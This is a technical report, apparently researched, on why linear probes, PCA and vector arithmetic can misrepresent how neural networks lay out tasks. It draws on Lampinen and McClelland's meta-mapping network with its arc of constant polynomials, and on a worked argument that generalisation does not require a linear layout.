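# Why linear probes can mislead about how neural networks represent tasks

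## Task representations, linear probes and what probe scores are taken to show

A neural network can perform many tasks with one fixed set of weights. In this report, a *task* is a mapping from inputs to outputs that someone asks the network to carry out. A large language model shown the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" will answer "early" with "late", but if it is shown English words paired with French ones, it will translate instead. The weights are the same in both cases, so the activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) must differ. Researchers can often trace most of the difference to one internal vector, called the *task representation*, r.

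Researchers often study such vectors with linear tools. They fit straight-line relations, average vectors, subtract one from another, or find the directions in which the vectors vary most. These methods are quick and often give tidy results, but whether the results accurately reflect how a network organises its tasks depends on assumptions that frequently go unstated.

### Encoder and reader

The network can be split into an *encoder*, E, and a *reader*, F. The encoder takes whatever specifies the task (examples, an instruction, a cue) and produces r. The reader takes r and an input x and produces the output F(r, x). Networks differ in how r reaches the reader. When tasks form a family, a few *task parameters* identify each member, such as the coefficients of a polynomial or the n in "add n".

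The simplest design concatenates r with the input x. The reader's first layer then computes σ(Ax + Br + b), where A and B are weight matrices, b is a constant vector and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. At this layer, r can only shift the sums passed to σ. If the task is to multiply x by some coefficient, σ and the later layers have to perform the multiplication.

A *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network, gives r more direct control. Lampinen and McClelland (2020) built such a system in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks* and trained it on polynomials, card games, visual concepts and small video games. Its encoder infers a task from examples by turning each input–output pair into a vector, taking the largest value in each coordinate across the examples, and processing the result into r, a vector of 512 numbers. A four-layer hypernetwork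 H maps r to the weights of a task network T. If we ignore the layers that all tasks share, F(r, x) = T(x; H(r)), so r determines the weights by which T multiplies its input. This design outperformed a version that supplied r as an extra input.

Nobody designs E or F in a language model, so the researcher has to find where to divide the model into the two. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran a model on a set of examples followed by a dummy query and copied the vector at the last position after an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on the real query without the examples and inserted the copied vector at the same layer. Across 18 simple tasks, this method kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the same run without the inserted vector reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override the prompt. When the prompt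 contained examples of "next letter" but the inserted vector was for "to upper case", the model capitalised with 77% accuracy.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of the model that carry this information. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. For each head they averaged its output over many prompts for one task, put the average into a run whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose. Adding up the averages of the most effective heads gives a *function vector*, which makes the model perform the task when a researcher adds it to the activations. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, ten heads were enough: the function vector raised mean accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples in the prompt.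 (The test used only queries that the model answered correctly when it had ten examples.)

There is also evidence that the two halves develop together. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on four kinds of regression problem that differed in which 4 of 16 input dimensions mattered. Partway through training, the model's internal vectors for one kind had separated from those for the other three, which still formed a single cluster. Swapping vectors between clusters raised the error sharply, while swapping them within the shared cluster had little effect. By the end of training, all four kinds had separated and every swap raised the error, which indicates that the vector determined which procedure the model used.

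Representing a task as one vector is still a simplification. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, report that fixed vectors fail on tasks that need several steps of reasoning over the input. They show that the examples in a prompt change each attention head's output from u′ to exactly u = wu′ + b, where w is the share of attention left for the rest of the text and b is what the head retrieves from the examples. Because w multiplies a quantity that depends on the current input, the prompt in effect alters the layer's weights, so it acts more like a hypernetwork than an added vector. Researchers also disagree about where to look for r. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) calls the question of which activations count as task vectors "still somewhat controversial".

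### The linear tools

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on frozen activations to predict a chosen property. Suppose the property is a list of task parameters c, and the researcher has r for many tasks. The probe predicts ĉ = Wr + b, and least squares picks the W and b that minimise

Σᵢ ‖cᵢ − Wrᵢ − b‖².

If Z is the matrix whose rows are the vectors rᵢ, each with a 1 appended, and C is the matrix whose rows are the cᵢ, the solution is (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀC whenever the inverse exists. The usual score is

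R² = 1 − Σᵢ ‖cᵢ − ĉᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖cᵢ − c̄‖²,

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the mean c̄. For categories the probe is a linear classifier and the score is its accuracy. *Probe score* will mean either one, on held-out data.

Take the tasks "add 1", "add 2" and "add 3", with the number added as the parameter c, and let the representation r be a single number. If the three representations are 2, 4 and 6, then c = r/2 and R² is 1. If they are 1, 4 and 9, the encoder has squared the parameter, but the best straight-line fit still has an R² of 0.98. A linear probe can therefore score highly over a narrow range of tasks even when the relationship between r and c is curved.

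Least squares can also test how r is formed. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each example in a prompt and regressed the whole prompt's function vector on these vectors. The fit was good (mean R² of at least 0.875), and the reconstructed vector kept most of the original's effect on the model. The contributions of examples therefore roughly add, but this doesn't show whether *different tasks* lie along lines.

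*Principal component analysis* finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. If four tasks are represented by the vectors (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1), the first component lies along the first coordinate and accounts for 99% of the variance. A plot of that component alone would show the four tasks as only two points.

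*Vector differences* treat a change of task as a step in a fixed direction. Todd and colleagues took function vectors for copying the first item of a list, copying the last item, and naming the capital of the first, and computed

Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy.

Vector arithmetic works for some tasks but not others. In GPT-J, the composed vector scored 60% on naming the capital of the last country in a list, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted directly and 32% for a ten-example prompt. A vector composed the same way for translating the last word into French scored 6%, compared with 45% for the prompt.

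*Representational similarity analysis* measures the distances between every pair of representations and between the corresponding task parameters, then correlates the two sets of distances. For example, the parameters of "add 1", "add 2" and "add 10" lie 1, 8 and 9 apart, so representations lying 2, 16 and 18 apart would give a correlation of 1. Hendel and colleagues made a simpler distance comparison with 50 vectors per task, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. Representational similarity analysis fits no linear map, but in its usual form it uses straight-line distance in r to measure how alike two tasks are.

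### The case for linear probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes under that name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Probes became popular because they have useful properties. Training one leaves the network unchanged. It is also a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and a difference between two layers' scores reflects the layers rather than chance in the optimisation. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. No other method that needs so little compute gives such a direct comparison across depth. However, the paper also found that in an untrained network for recognising digits, random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a good score does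 not by itself show that training created the structure the probe detects.

The main argument for linear probes is that they can compute very little on their own. A large nonlinear probe might learn to solve the problem itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network. A linear probe cannot even compute the exclusive-or of two coordinates, so when it recovers a property, the network has usually done most of the computation. Lee and Kondor (2026) add a formal argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. If two models with linear final layers give identical output scores on every input, then under mild conditions their last hidden representations differ only by an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift). The best attainable fit of a linear probe is the same before and after such a map, so it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

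A second theoretical argument, made in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026), starts from the architecture. The parts of a transformer exchange information through linear maps, and the paper proves that any feature such a map can decode must lie in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. This explains much of the success of linear methods, but the theorem assumes linear decodability, so it applies less widely than it may seem to. Lee and Kondor's theorem concerns the final readout, but a task representation normally occurs many nonlinear layers earlier.

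### Two maps that are easy to confuse

The encoder maps task parameters to the representation r, and this map describes how the tasks are laid out there. The reader then maps r to behaviour. Either map can be nonlinear, and the consequences depend on which one is.

If the layout is curved, a linear probe understates what r contains. In the squared example above, r determines the task completely, yet the probe makes errors. Averaging also fails, because the midpoint between "add 1" and "add 3" is 5, while "add 2" is at 4. Saurez and colleagues produced a much starker case when they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The nonlinear layer reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. The probe succeeded in exactly those runs where the network happened to arrange its numbers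 in a circle. This experiment probed for the answer to an arithmetic problem rather than the identity of a task, but in both cases a low probe score can reflect the format of the information rather than its absence.

If the reader is nonlinear, a probe may recover the task parameters perfectly and still poorly predict what happens when someone edits r. For example, a reader might capitalise when r is below some threshold and translate when it is above. Halfway between the two tasks, it would still do one or the other, and a long step in r might change nothing. Real readers show signs of this behaviour. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work when added in early and middle layers but lose most of their effect in late ones, which suggests that they trigger nonlinear computation in the layers that follow. Lampinen and McClelland call the map from task representation to behaviour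 in their own model "highly non-linear".

Much of the literature uses one name, the *linear representation hypothesis*, for both maps. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The current usage goes back to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who meant that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The survey separates several later readings. The strong reading, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week. The weak reading claims this only for some features, which makes it almost impossible to refute. A causal reading also requires that adding the direction to an activation changes the concept in the output. Many papers test none of these readings and cite the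 hypothesis to justify linear methods.

To remedy this, Lee and colleagues recommend specifying the model, layer, feature and data for every such claim. The choice of feature alone can determine the result. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes scored 62–75% for "black or white" and 99% for "mine or yours". The survey also divides the hypothesis into two questions, which correspond to the two maps. The first is whether some linear function of the representation predicts the feature to within a set error, which concerns how the representation forms. The second is whether the network uses it, which only an intervention can settle. For tasks, the first question gives a usable definition, in which representations are *linearly organised* if the task parameters are linear functions of r, up to a small error.

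### Three premises

A linear analysis supports a conclusion about how a network organises its tasks only if three premises hold. The following sections test them in this order.

1. A network that generalises over tasks must lay them out linearly. The thought is that a network which performs tasks it never met in training cannot have memorised them one by one, so its representations must follow some system, and the natural system is a linear one. On this premise a low probe score counts as evidence that the network has not grasped the family of tasks.

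2. Each task has one representation. Averaging r over many prompts makes sense if the prompts yield noisy copies of a single vector, and so does speaking of *the* difference between two tasks. The clusters that Hendel and colleagues found fit this premise, though they show only that vectors for one task lie near each other under the prompts they tried.

3. Probe scores and variance show what the network uses. A property that a probe decodes well, or that accounts for much of the variance, then counts as important to the computation, and a property that scores low on both counts as marginal. This premise carries a conclusion about the encoder's layout over to the reader, which the probe never examines.

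## A network that generalised with a curved layout of its tasks

One of the first doubts that a generalising network must lay out its tasks linearly came from work on how people adapt to tasks they have never practised. Someone who has always played poker to win, for example, can play to lose fairly well at the first attempt. In 2020 Lampinen and McClelland, of Stanford's psychology department, built a network that could make the same kind of switch, and most of their paper is about how well it did so. The warning about linear analysis is in the supplement, where they examined how the network had arranged a family of polynomials and found that the layout was orderly but curved.

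### From examples to a task, and from one task to another

For a polynomial such as 2x + 1, the encoder receives 50 examples, each consisting of a point and the polynomial's value there. It merges them into a single task representation, r.

The hypernetwork uses r to adjust a set of weights that already exists. As Lampinen (2020), in *A Computational Framework for Learning and Transforming Task Representations*, sets out, a layer of the task network that receives a vector h computes

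(W₀ + W′)h + (b₀ + b′).

Here W₀ and b₀ are default weights shared by all tasks, and W′ and b′ are corrections that the hypernetwork computes from r. For polynomials, the task network T has three such layers, followed by a shared layer that converts their output into a number. Training compares that number with the polynomial's true value, including at points outside the 50 examples, and adjusts every part of the system together. Storing the examples is therefore not enough for the encoder, because r has to specify the polynomial at other points too.

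Lampinen and McClelland's new idea was the *meta-mapping*, a function that takes one task and returns another, such as "multiply by 3" or "try to lose". Their network handles a meta-mapping just as it handles a polynomial, except that the inputs and outputs are task vectors. The procedure for "multiply by 3" is as follows.

1. The encoder receives pairs of task vectors, each pair consisting of the vector for some polynomial p and the vector for 3p. It merges them into a single vector m, which represents the meta-mapping.
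2. The hypernetwork H turns m into weights for the task network.
3. With those weights, the task network takes the vector r for another polynomial q and outputs a new vector, r′ = T(r; H(m)).
4. The hypernetwork turns r′ into weights, and the task network uses them to evaluate the new polynomial at any point x. If the transformation has worked, the answer is 3q(x).

Lampinen and McClelland call the test *zero-shot* because, when q is a test case, the network has never received any values of 3q. In training, the error for step 3 is the squared distance between r′ and the vector that the encoder produces from examples of 3q. Both levels use the same encoder, hypernetwork and task network. Giving the meta-mappings their own encoder and hypernetwork lowered the zero-shot scores by four to six percentage points. Adding one fixed vector per meta-mapping would have been even simpler, but the supplement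 proves that this could not represent all the polynomial mappings.

To save memory, Lampinen and McClelland stopped the error from step 3 from flowing back into the task vectors. Training the meta-mappings therefore could not directly move the vectors for q and 3q to positions that would make multiplication easy, though it could still affect the layout indirectly by changing the weights of the shared encoder.

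### The polynomial experiment

Each task was to evaluate one polynomial of degree at most 2 in four variables, for instance 2.39 + 3.07y + 0.20x² − 2.23y². The task parameters are the polynomial's coefficients, of which there are up to 15: one constant, four for the single variables, and ten for squares and products. Lampinen and McClelland drew 100 polynomials at random. For each one, they chose the number of variables, from zero to four with equal probability, and then included each possible term with probability one half.

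They defined 36 meta-mappings and trained the network on 20 of them: squaring, adding −3, −1, 1 or 3, multiplying by −3, −1 or 3, and 12 permutations of the variables. The 16 held-out meta-mappings were adding 2 or −2, multiplying by 2 or −2, and 12 other permutations. The examples for every meta-mapping came from 60 of the 100 polynomials, and they also trained the network on the transformed versions of those 60 as ordinary tasks. With the 100 originals, this makes 100 + 60 × 36 = 2,260 training polynomials. They did not train it on the 40 × 36 = 1,440 transformed versions of the other 40.

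Lampinen and McClelland measured performance as

100% × (1 − loss/c),

where the loss is the network's mean squared error and c is the mean squared error of a model that always answers 0. If the polynomial is the constant 3 and the network answers 2 everywhere, the loss is 1, c is 9 and the score is 89%. A network that does worse than always answering 0 gets a negative score. The formula resembles R² with zero in place of the mean, but it grades the network's own answers and involves no probe.

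The table gives averages over five runs. "Without adaptation" means the network kept using the vector for the original polynomial when it should have switched to the transformed one.

| Meta-mapping | Transformed polynomial | Loss | c | Score | Score without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | 0.317 | 18.8 | 98.3% | 4.2% |
| Trained | Held out | 1.85 | 16.7 | 89.0% | 4.3% |
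| Held out | Trained | 0.97 | 12.4 | 92.1% | 20.6% |
| Held out | Held out | 1.56 | 10.8 | 85.5% | 19.3% |

The zero-shot scores are therefore 89.0% for meta-mappings that the network had trained on (with a 95% interval of 88.2 to 90.0) and 85.5% for those it had not. Both are far above the scores without adaptation, but they have limits as evidence of good generalisation. At 89%, the typical error is still about a third as large as the typical right answer. The held-out constants, 2 and −2, lie between constants that the network had practised, so those tests require only interpolation. Some of the held-out tasks are also trivial, because permuting the variables of a constant polynomial changes nothing. This probably explains why the scores without adaptation are higher for the held-out meta-mappings, three-quarters of which are permutations.

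A simpler test, with no meta-mapping, bears more directly on the layout. Lampinen and McClelland gave the encoder 50 examples of a polynomial from outside the training set and had the network predict the polynomial's values at new points. It scored 94.8%, compared with 99.8% for polynomials it had trained on. Its score was already high at about 15 examples, the minimum that even an ideal least-squares fit needs to determine 15 coefficients. So the encoder and the reader generalise over the family without meta-mappings. The alternative design, which concatenates r with the input, did about as well on this test (95.7%) and had difficulty only with the meta-mappings.

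The same approach worked on tasks that contradicted a network's training. One network learned many variants of five betting games with two-card hands, but it never trained on a losing version of the poker-like game. After it transformed its vector for winning at that game, it earned 85% of the best possible return when the goal was to lose. People who had learned the game earned 64% when the experimenters asked them to lose. In small video games, another network had to collect, or push off the board, objects that had always reduced its score. It reached 88% of the best possible reward in the collecting game and 72% in the pushing game. However, the analysis of how tasks are laid out covers only the polynomials.

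### An arc of constants

Lampinen and McClelland ran a principal component analysis on the trained network's vectors and plotted the first two components. The constant polynomials, which give the same value whatever the input, lay in order of value along a semicircle at the outside of the plot. Polynomials in more variables stretched towards the middle, where the meta-mappings also lay.

At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers also plotted what the meta-mappings do to this arrangement, using newly trained networks because they had not kept the earlier ones. Each plot has an arrow from a polynomial's vector to the vector the meta-mapping produces from it. Under "multiply by 3", points moved outwards, and the constants also slid along the arc, the positive ones towards the high end and the negative ones towards the low end. Stretching a number line bent into an arc would have the same effect.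 Adding 3 rotated the arrangement and expanded it slightly. Squaring rotated it and folded it, moving the negative constants to the positive side. The folding is weak evidence of curvature, because squaring turns both 2 and −2 into 4, so a straight number line would also have to fold.

The arrows generally ended close to the vectors that the encoder produces from examples of the target polynomials, even though the mapping had been trained on only 60 of the 1,200 polynomials in each plot. Permutations of the variables were much harder to interpret, which Lampinen and McClelland attribute to the structure of the variables needing many more than two dimensions.

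The layout looked much the same across training runs, even though the runs differed in their initial weights and in which polynomials and meta-mappings the network trained on, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. Such plots need to be compared with care because the signs and order of principal components are arbitrary. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which used 20 separately trained networks, first rotated 19 of the networks' spaces to match the remaining one as closely as possible. The general shape of the polynomial layout doesn't depend on such a step, because an arc is still an arc when rotated or mirrored. Finer details varied between runs. In most runs, the vector for multiplying by a number was more similar to the vectors for constants of the same sign, but in one run it was more similar to those of the opposite sign.

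It is less clear why the constants lie on the outside. Lampinen and McClelland suggest that constants are the easiest tasks to learn, so their vectors receive consistent updates from early in training and grow longest. Other experiments have directly examined this pull towards simple tasks. There are at least two other possible explanations. Under the sampling rule, at least a fifth of the polynomials are constants on average, which gives them considerable influence over the leading components. The plot also shows only two dimensions of a 512-dimensional vector, so a polynomial whose vector extends a long way in some other direction would still appear near the middle. Comparing the lengths of the full vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

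### Cautions in the supplement

Lampinen and McClelland's central caution, which they give before the plots, is that "when the task is non-linear, linear representation analyses can be misleading". In their network, r affects behaviour only through the hypernetwork, which is nonlinear, so equal steps in r need not produce equal changes in the polynomial. (One passage of the supplement describes the task network for polynomials as linear, while the table of settings lists three layers. The hypernetwork makes the mapping from r to behaviour nonlinear either way.) They concluded that their model could generalise well without a linear layout.

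They also warned that simple tasks may dominate the representations, and that one task may have several different vectors, just as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are two ways to write one function. The points about simple tasks and nonlinearity came from a study of simpler models that Lampinen did with Katherine Hermann. In the supplement, they said only that those findings may also apply here, and concluded that it is difficult to be certain what the representations mean.

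If the layout were additive, the vectors for the constants 2 and 3 would sum to the vector for 5, but Lampinen and McClelland report that this is "clearly untrue for our model". An arc would not usually be additive, because the sum of two arrows from the centre of a circle to its edge usually ends off the circle. They describe the constants as lying, approximately, in a "compressed polar coordinate system", in which the angle corresponds to the constant's value. They add that such a layout may support generalisation better than a more intuitive one. Testing this suggestion would require a comparable network with a straight layout, which they did not train.

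Principal component analysis is also a linear method, so the same cautions apply to it. The complex polynomials may well appear near the centre only because of the method, for the reason given above. The arc is less likely to be an artefact, because projecting a straight line onto two directions cannot bend it.

### Curvature and linear decoding

The plots show the constant polynomials on an arc, so the encoder isn't linear. A linear encoder would give each polynomial the vector r = Ac + d, where c is the list of its 15 coefficients, A is a matrix and d is a constant vector. Constant polynomials differ in only one coefficient, so their vectors would lie on a straight line, and every projection would show a straight line or a single point. The network therefore generalised without a straight layout, at least for the constants.

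It does not follow that a linear probe would fail. The task parameters can be linear functions of r even if r is a curved function of them. As an artificial example, let a constant c run from −π/2 to π/2, and let its representation be

r = (cos c, sin c, 0.01c).

A plot of the first two principal components would look almost exactly like a semicircle. But a linear probe could recover c without error by multiplying the third coordinate by 100. That coordinate accounts for so little of the variance that a reader would not suspect it from the plot.

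Even the two plotted dimensions might be enough for a high probe score. If constants lie evenly along a perfect semicircle and the angle is proportional to the constant, the best linear fit from the two coordinates has an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986. The fit is worse if the angle grows more slowly for large constants. If it grows with the square root of a constant's size, R² is about 0.87 for points spread evenly along the arc. These figures are not estimates for the actual network, whose arc is only approximate, but they show that a visible curve is weak evidence of how well a linear regression will fit.

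Lampinen and McClelland report no linear probe of the coefficients. The closest they come is training the network on six additional classification tasks, which were to decide whether a polynomial was constant, whether its constant term was zero, and whether each of the four variables mattered. The classifier was the task network, with weights from the hypernetwork, so it was not a linear probe, and it was trained alongside everything else. This extra training may have helped to separate the constants from the other polynomials. The network did not need it to generalise, since the zero-shot score for trained meta-mappings was slightly higher without it (89.7%).

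The paper shows curvature in the leading components of r, but leaves open whether the full vector is linearly decodable. Lampinen and McClelland found that the meta-mappings for adding a number lay in a line in components 3 and 4, ordered by the number's absolute value, and something similar could be true of the polynomials' coefficients. The arc also concerns only one of the 15 coefficients, in tasks where the other 14 are zero. The plots give no comparable picture of how the network arranges the others, such as the coefficient of x².

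The missing measurement would require only fitting a linear map from all 512 numbers to the 15 coefficients, using the training polynomials, and computing R² on polynomials outside the training set. A high R² would mean that the network is linearly organised despite the arc, so it would not be an exception to the premise in the form that matters for probing. A low R² would make the network a clear counterexample, because it scores 94.8% on new polynomials even though a linear probe could not recover which polynomial it was evaluating.

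## Why correct behaviour does not require a linear layout

A network does not have to lay tasks out linearly to generalise over them. Given any network that generalises, we can describe another that gives the same outputs but arranges its tasks quite differently. Nobody has yet fitted the regression that would show whether Lampinen and McClelland's polynomial network is linearly organised, but this argument does not depend on the result.

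### The argument, premise by premise

Let t be the examples or instruction that specify a task, so that r = E(t) and the network's answer is F(E(t), x). Now choose a map g that sends every representation to a new vector and never sends two different representations to the same one. Such a map has an inverse, g⁻¹. The second network has the encoder g∘E, which applies E and then g, and the reader F′(r, x) = F(g⁻¹(r), x), which first undoes g. Its answer is

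F′(g(E(t)), x) = F(g⁻¹(g(E(t))), x) = F(E(t), x).

The two networks give the same output for every t and every x, including tasks outside the training set. A network that scores 94.8% on new polynomials therefore has a counterpart with a different layout and the same score. The outputs also match on noisy examples, because any noise in t passes through E before g acts.

Set out as an argument against the claim, the steps are:

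1. Every part of the network that uses r belongs to the reader F.
2. The map g has an inverse on the set of vectors that the encoder can produce.
3. So the second network gives the same output as the first for every task and every input.
4. For some maps g, a linear probe scores much lower on g(r) than on r.
5. The architecture can express the second network, and training can find it.
6. So a network can generalise without being linearly organised.

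Premise 1 holds by design in a hypernetwork. Applying it to a transformer takes more care, because many later components use the same vector. All of them count as the reader, so each has to undo g. Premise 2 only restricts which g we choose.

For premise 4, suppose a linear probe f recovers some property from r. As Lee and Kondor point out, the probe that gives the same scores in the new coordinates is f∘g⁻¹. If g is affine, f∘g⁻¹ is also linear, so a linear probe works just as well. If g bends the space, f∘g⁻¹ is usually not linear, and the best linear probe may do worse, or better if g straightens a curved layout. Behaviour alone gives no reason to prefer either layout.

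Steps 1 to 4 are enough to refute the claim that good behaviour *entails* a linear layout. How much this matters for real networks depends on premise 5, the only one that needs evidence.

### Multiplication tasks on an arc

A small example shows how far a probe score can fall. The tasks are y = a·x, with a uniform on [−1, 1]. If r is simply a, a linear probe has an R² of 1. Now bend this line around a circle by setting

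r = (cos ka, sin ka).

As a runs from −1 to 1, the angle runs from −k to k, so the tasks lie on an arc of 2k radians. If k is less than π, no two tasks share a vector. The reader divides the angle of r by k to recover a, then multiplies a by x, which gives the exact answer for every a.

The linear probe predicts a from cos ka, sin ka and a constant. The cosine is no help, because it has the same value at a and −a, and it is also uncorrelated with the sine. R² is therefore the squared correlation between a and sin ka. Both have mean zero, so the pieces are

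Var(a) = 1/3,

Cov(a, sin ka) = ∫₀¹ a sin ka da = (sin k − k cos k)/k²,

Var(sin ka) = ∫₀¹ sin² ka da = 1/2 − sin 2k/(4k),

and together they give

R² = 3[(sin k − k cos k)/k²]² / (1/2 − sin 2k/(4k)).

The table evaluates this for four arcs. The last column gives the probe's estimate of a for the task "multiply by 1".

| Arc | k | R² | Estimate when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | π/4 | 0.999 | 0.96 |
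| 180° | π/2 | 0.986 | 0.81 |
| 270° | 3π/4 | 0.904 | 0.50 |
| 342° | 0.95π | 0.693 | 0.10 |

The network's behaviour is perfect in every row. Mild curvature barely worsens the probe's estimates, and the 180° row matches the idealised semicircle of constants. But on the strongly curved 342° arc, R² is 0.69 and the probe gets the order of the tasks wrong, because it estimates 0.66 for "multiply by 0.5" and 0.10 for "multiply by 1".

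As the arc closes into a full circle, R² approaches 6/π², or about 0.61. Other layouts can give a much lower R². For example, let r = (2 + a)(cos ka, sin ka) with k = 10π, which traces a spiral of ten turns. The length of r is 2 + a, so subtracting 2 from it recovers a, but the best linear probe has an R² of about 0.006.

Averaging can fail even where the probe does well. On the half circle, "multiply by 1" is (0, 1) and "multiply by −1" is (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), which has no angle, so the reader cannot recover a task from it. On a straight layout, the average would be "multiply by 0". On the 342° arc, the average of the vectors for the same two tasks falls in the gap between the ends, where the angle corresponds to multiplying by about 1.05 or −1.05.

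### How much a reader can undo

The algebra does not account for the computation needed to apply g⁻¹. A real reader has a fixed number of layers and units, and it must use them both to undo g and to perform the task.

A linear g multiplies r by an invertible matrix G. If the reader's first layer computes Br, replacing B with BG⁻¹ restores the old values exactly. But a linear g does not change the best probe score, so the argument needs a curved g, which takes nonlinear layers to undo. With enough units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, so a reader with a large enough spare hidden layer can approximate g⁻¹. Suppose the spare layer's error is at most ε, and that moving r by a distance δ never changes the output of F by more than Lδ. Then the outputs of the two networks differ by at most Lε, and the argument requires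 only that they be nearly equal.

The arc layout is also more sensitive to errors in r near its ends. On the 342° arc, the vectors for a = 1 and a = −1 are only 0.31 apart, but the reader has to treat them as opposite tasks. Its estimate of a must change by 2 across that gap, an average slope of more than 6, compared with a slope of 1 on the straight layout. A small error in r near either end could therefore reverse the sign of the answer. The straight layout has an advantage if training adds noise to r or if the encoder is imprecise.

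Without spare layers, the later part of a network can compensate for far fewer changes to a representation. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which linear changes can pass through a network's nonlinearity σ. These are the invertible matrices A for which some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. If σ leaves its input unchanged, every invertible A qualifies. If σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. If σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, A can only reorder them. *Relative Representations* (2024) lists a similar restriction for GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU, and suggests that such symmetries explain why separately trained networks develop representations with similar structure.

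Two points show why a rotation fails for ReLU. The vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) both become (1, 0) after ReLU. If they are rotated by 45° first, ReLU gives about (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0) instead. No matrix B can map (1, 0) to both of these vectors.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this by training a five-layer image classifier, transforming the values entering one layer's ReLU, freezing everything up to that layer, and retraining the later layers for 50 epochs. The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. This test is harsher than the reparameterisation argument in that a rotation before ReLU changes which information ReLU discards, whereas an invertible g discards none. Still, it shows that later layers do not automatically adapt to every change in their inputs.

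Transformers complicate this argument because their layers are joined by residual connections, so each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. In such networks, Godfrey and colleagues had to apply the same change at every layer that the connections join, and they found no equivalent result for points inside a block. A task vector in a language model usually lies in this running vector. A curved g would disturb the additions as well as how later layers read the vector, so the twin network might need a substantially different design.

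### What training finds

Even if an architecture can express many layouts, training might always produce the straight one. In the most complete mathematical treatment of this question, *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied a very simple kind of network, the two-layer linear network, which computes ŷ = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, the weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ give the same outputs as W₁ and W₂, which is the reparameterisation argument with a linear g. They derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error. With enough hidden units, the hidden vectors can be nearly arbitrary. For a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the outline of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

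Because W₂ is linear, a linear probe could still recover the hierarchy from the elephant. But the distances between items no longer matched the hierarchy, so representational similarity analysis would have been misleading.

Braun and colleagues then asked what would narrow the choice. Low generalisation error does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the *weights* does, and it forces the distances to reflect the task. A network with one hidden unit shows why. Let it compute y = x with weights q and 1/q. Noise in x has the same effect whatever q is, because the output depends only on the product of the weights. But if independent noise δ and ε enters the two weights, the product becomes

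(q + δ)(1/q + ε) ≈ 1 + δ/q + qε.

When both noise terms have variance s², the error has a variance of about s²(q² + 1/q²), which is smallest at q = 1 or −1. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in how well they tolerate noise, and a training method that favours tolerance will favour some layouts over others. The analysis covers all optimal solutions, regardless of how they are reached, so it does not predict which one ordinary training will find.

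Trained nonlinear networks provide more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer transformers from scratch on families of tasks that differ in one number. Each task vector was the average of the second attention layer's output over 200 prompts. For "add k", the vectors lay on a straight line in order of k, with more than 99.9% of the variance on the first principal component. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest k steered the model towards intermediate values of k.

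In the second family, each prompt was a series of points on a circle centred on the origin, and the task parameter was the circle's radius. The vectors for these prompts formed a smooth curve ordered by radius, with 94–97% of their variance on the first two components. Mixing the two end vectors still produced radii closer to the intended intermediate values than to either end. So the curve did not prevent straight-line steering, and a gentle curve does not prevent accurate probing either.

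Networks also use curved codes for things other than tasks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examines a transformer in which a group of attention heads writes each token's position along a smooth two-dimensional curve. Removing the position information from those heads' outputs raised the model's loss 38 times as much as control removals did, so the network uses the curved code. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reviews two earlier accounts of how language models represent numbers, one as a circle in base 10 and the other as a line, and notes that both had limited causal support. It also describes a study of a fine-tuned GPT-2 in which sine and cosine components of the number representations were critical for addition, which is the same kind of code as in the arc example.

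These cases and the arc of constant polynomials support premise 5 for mild curvature. None of them shows a trained network that generalises across tasks while a linear probe fails badly, and we cannot tell from the reparameterisation argument how common such networks are.

### When the reader is linear

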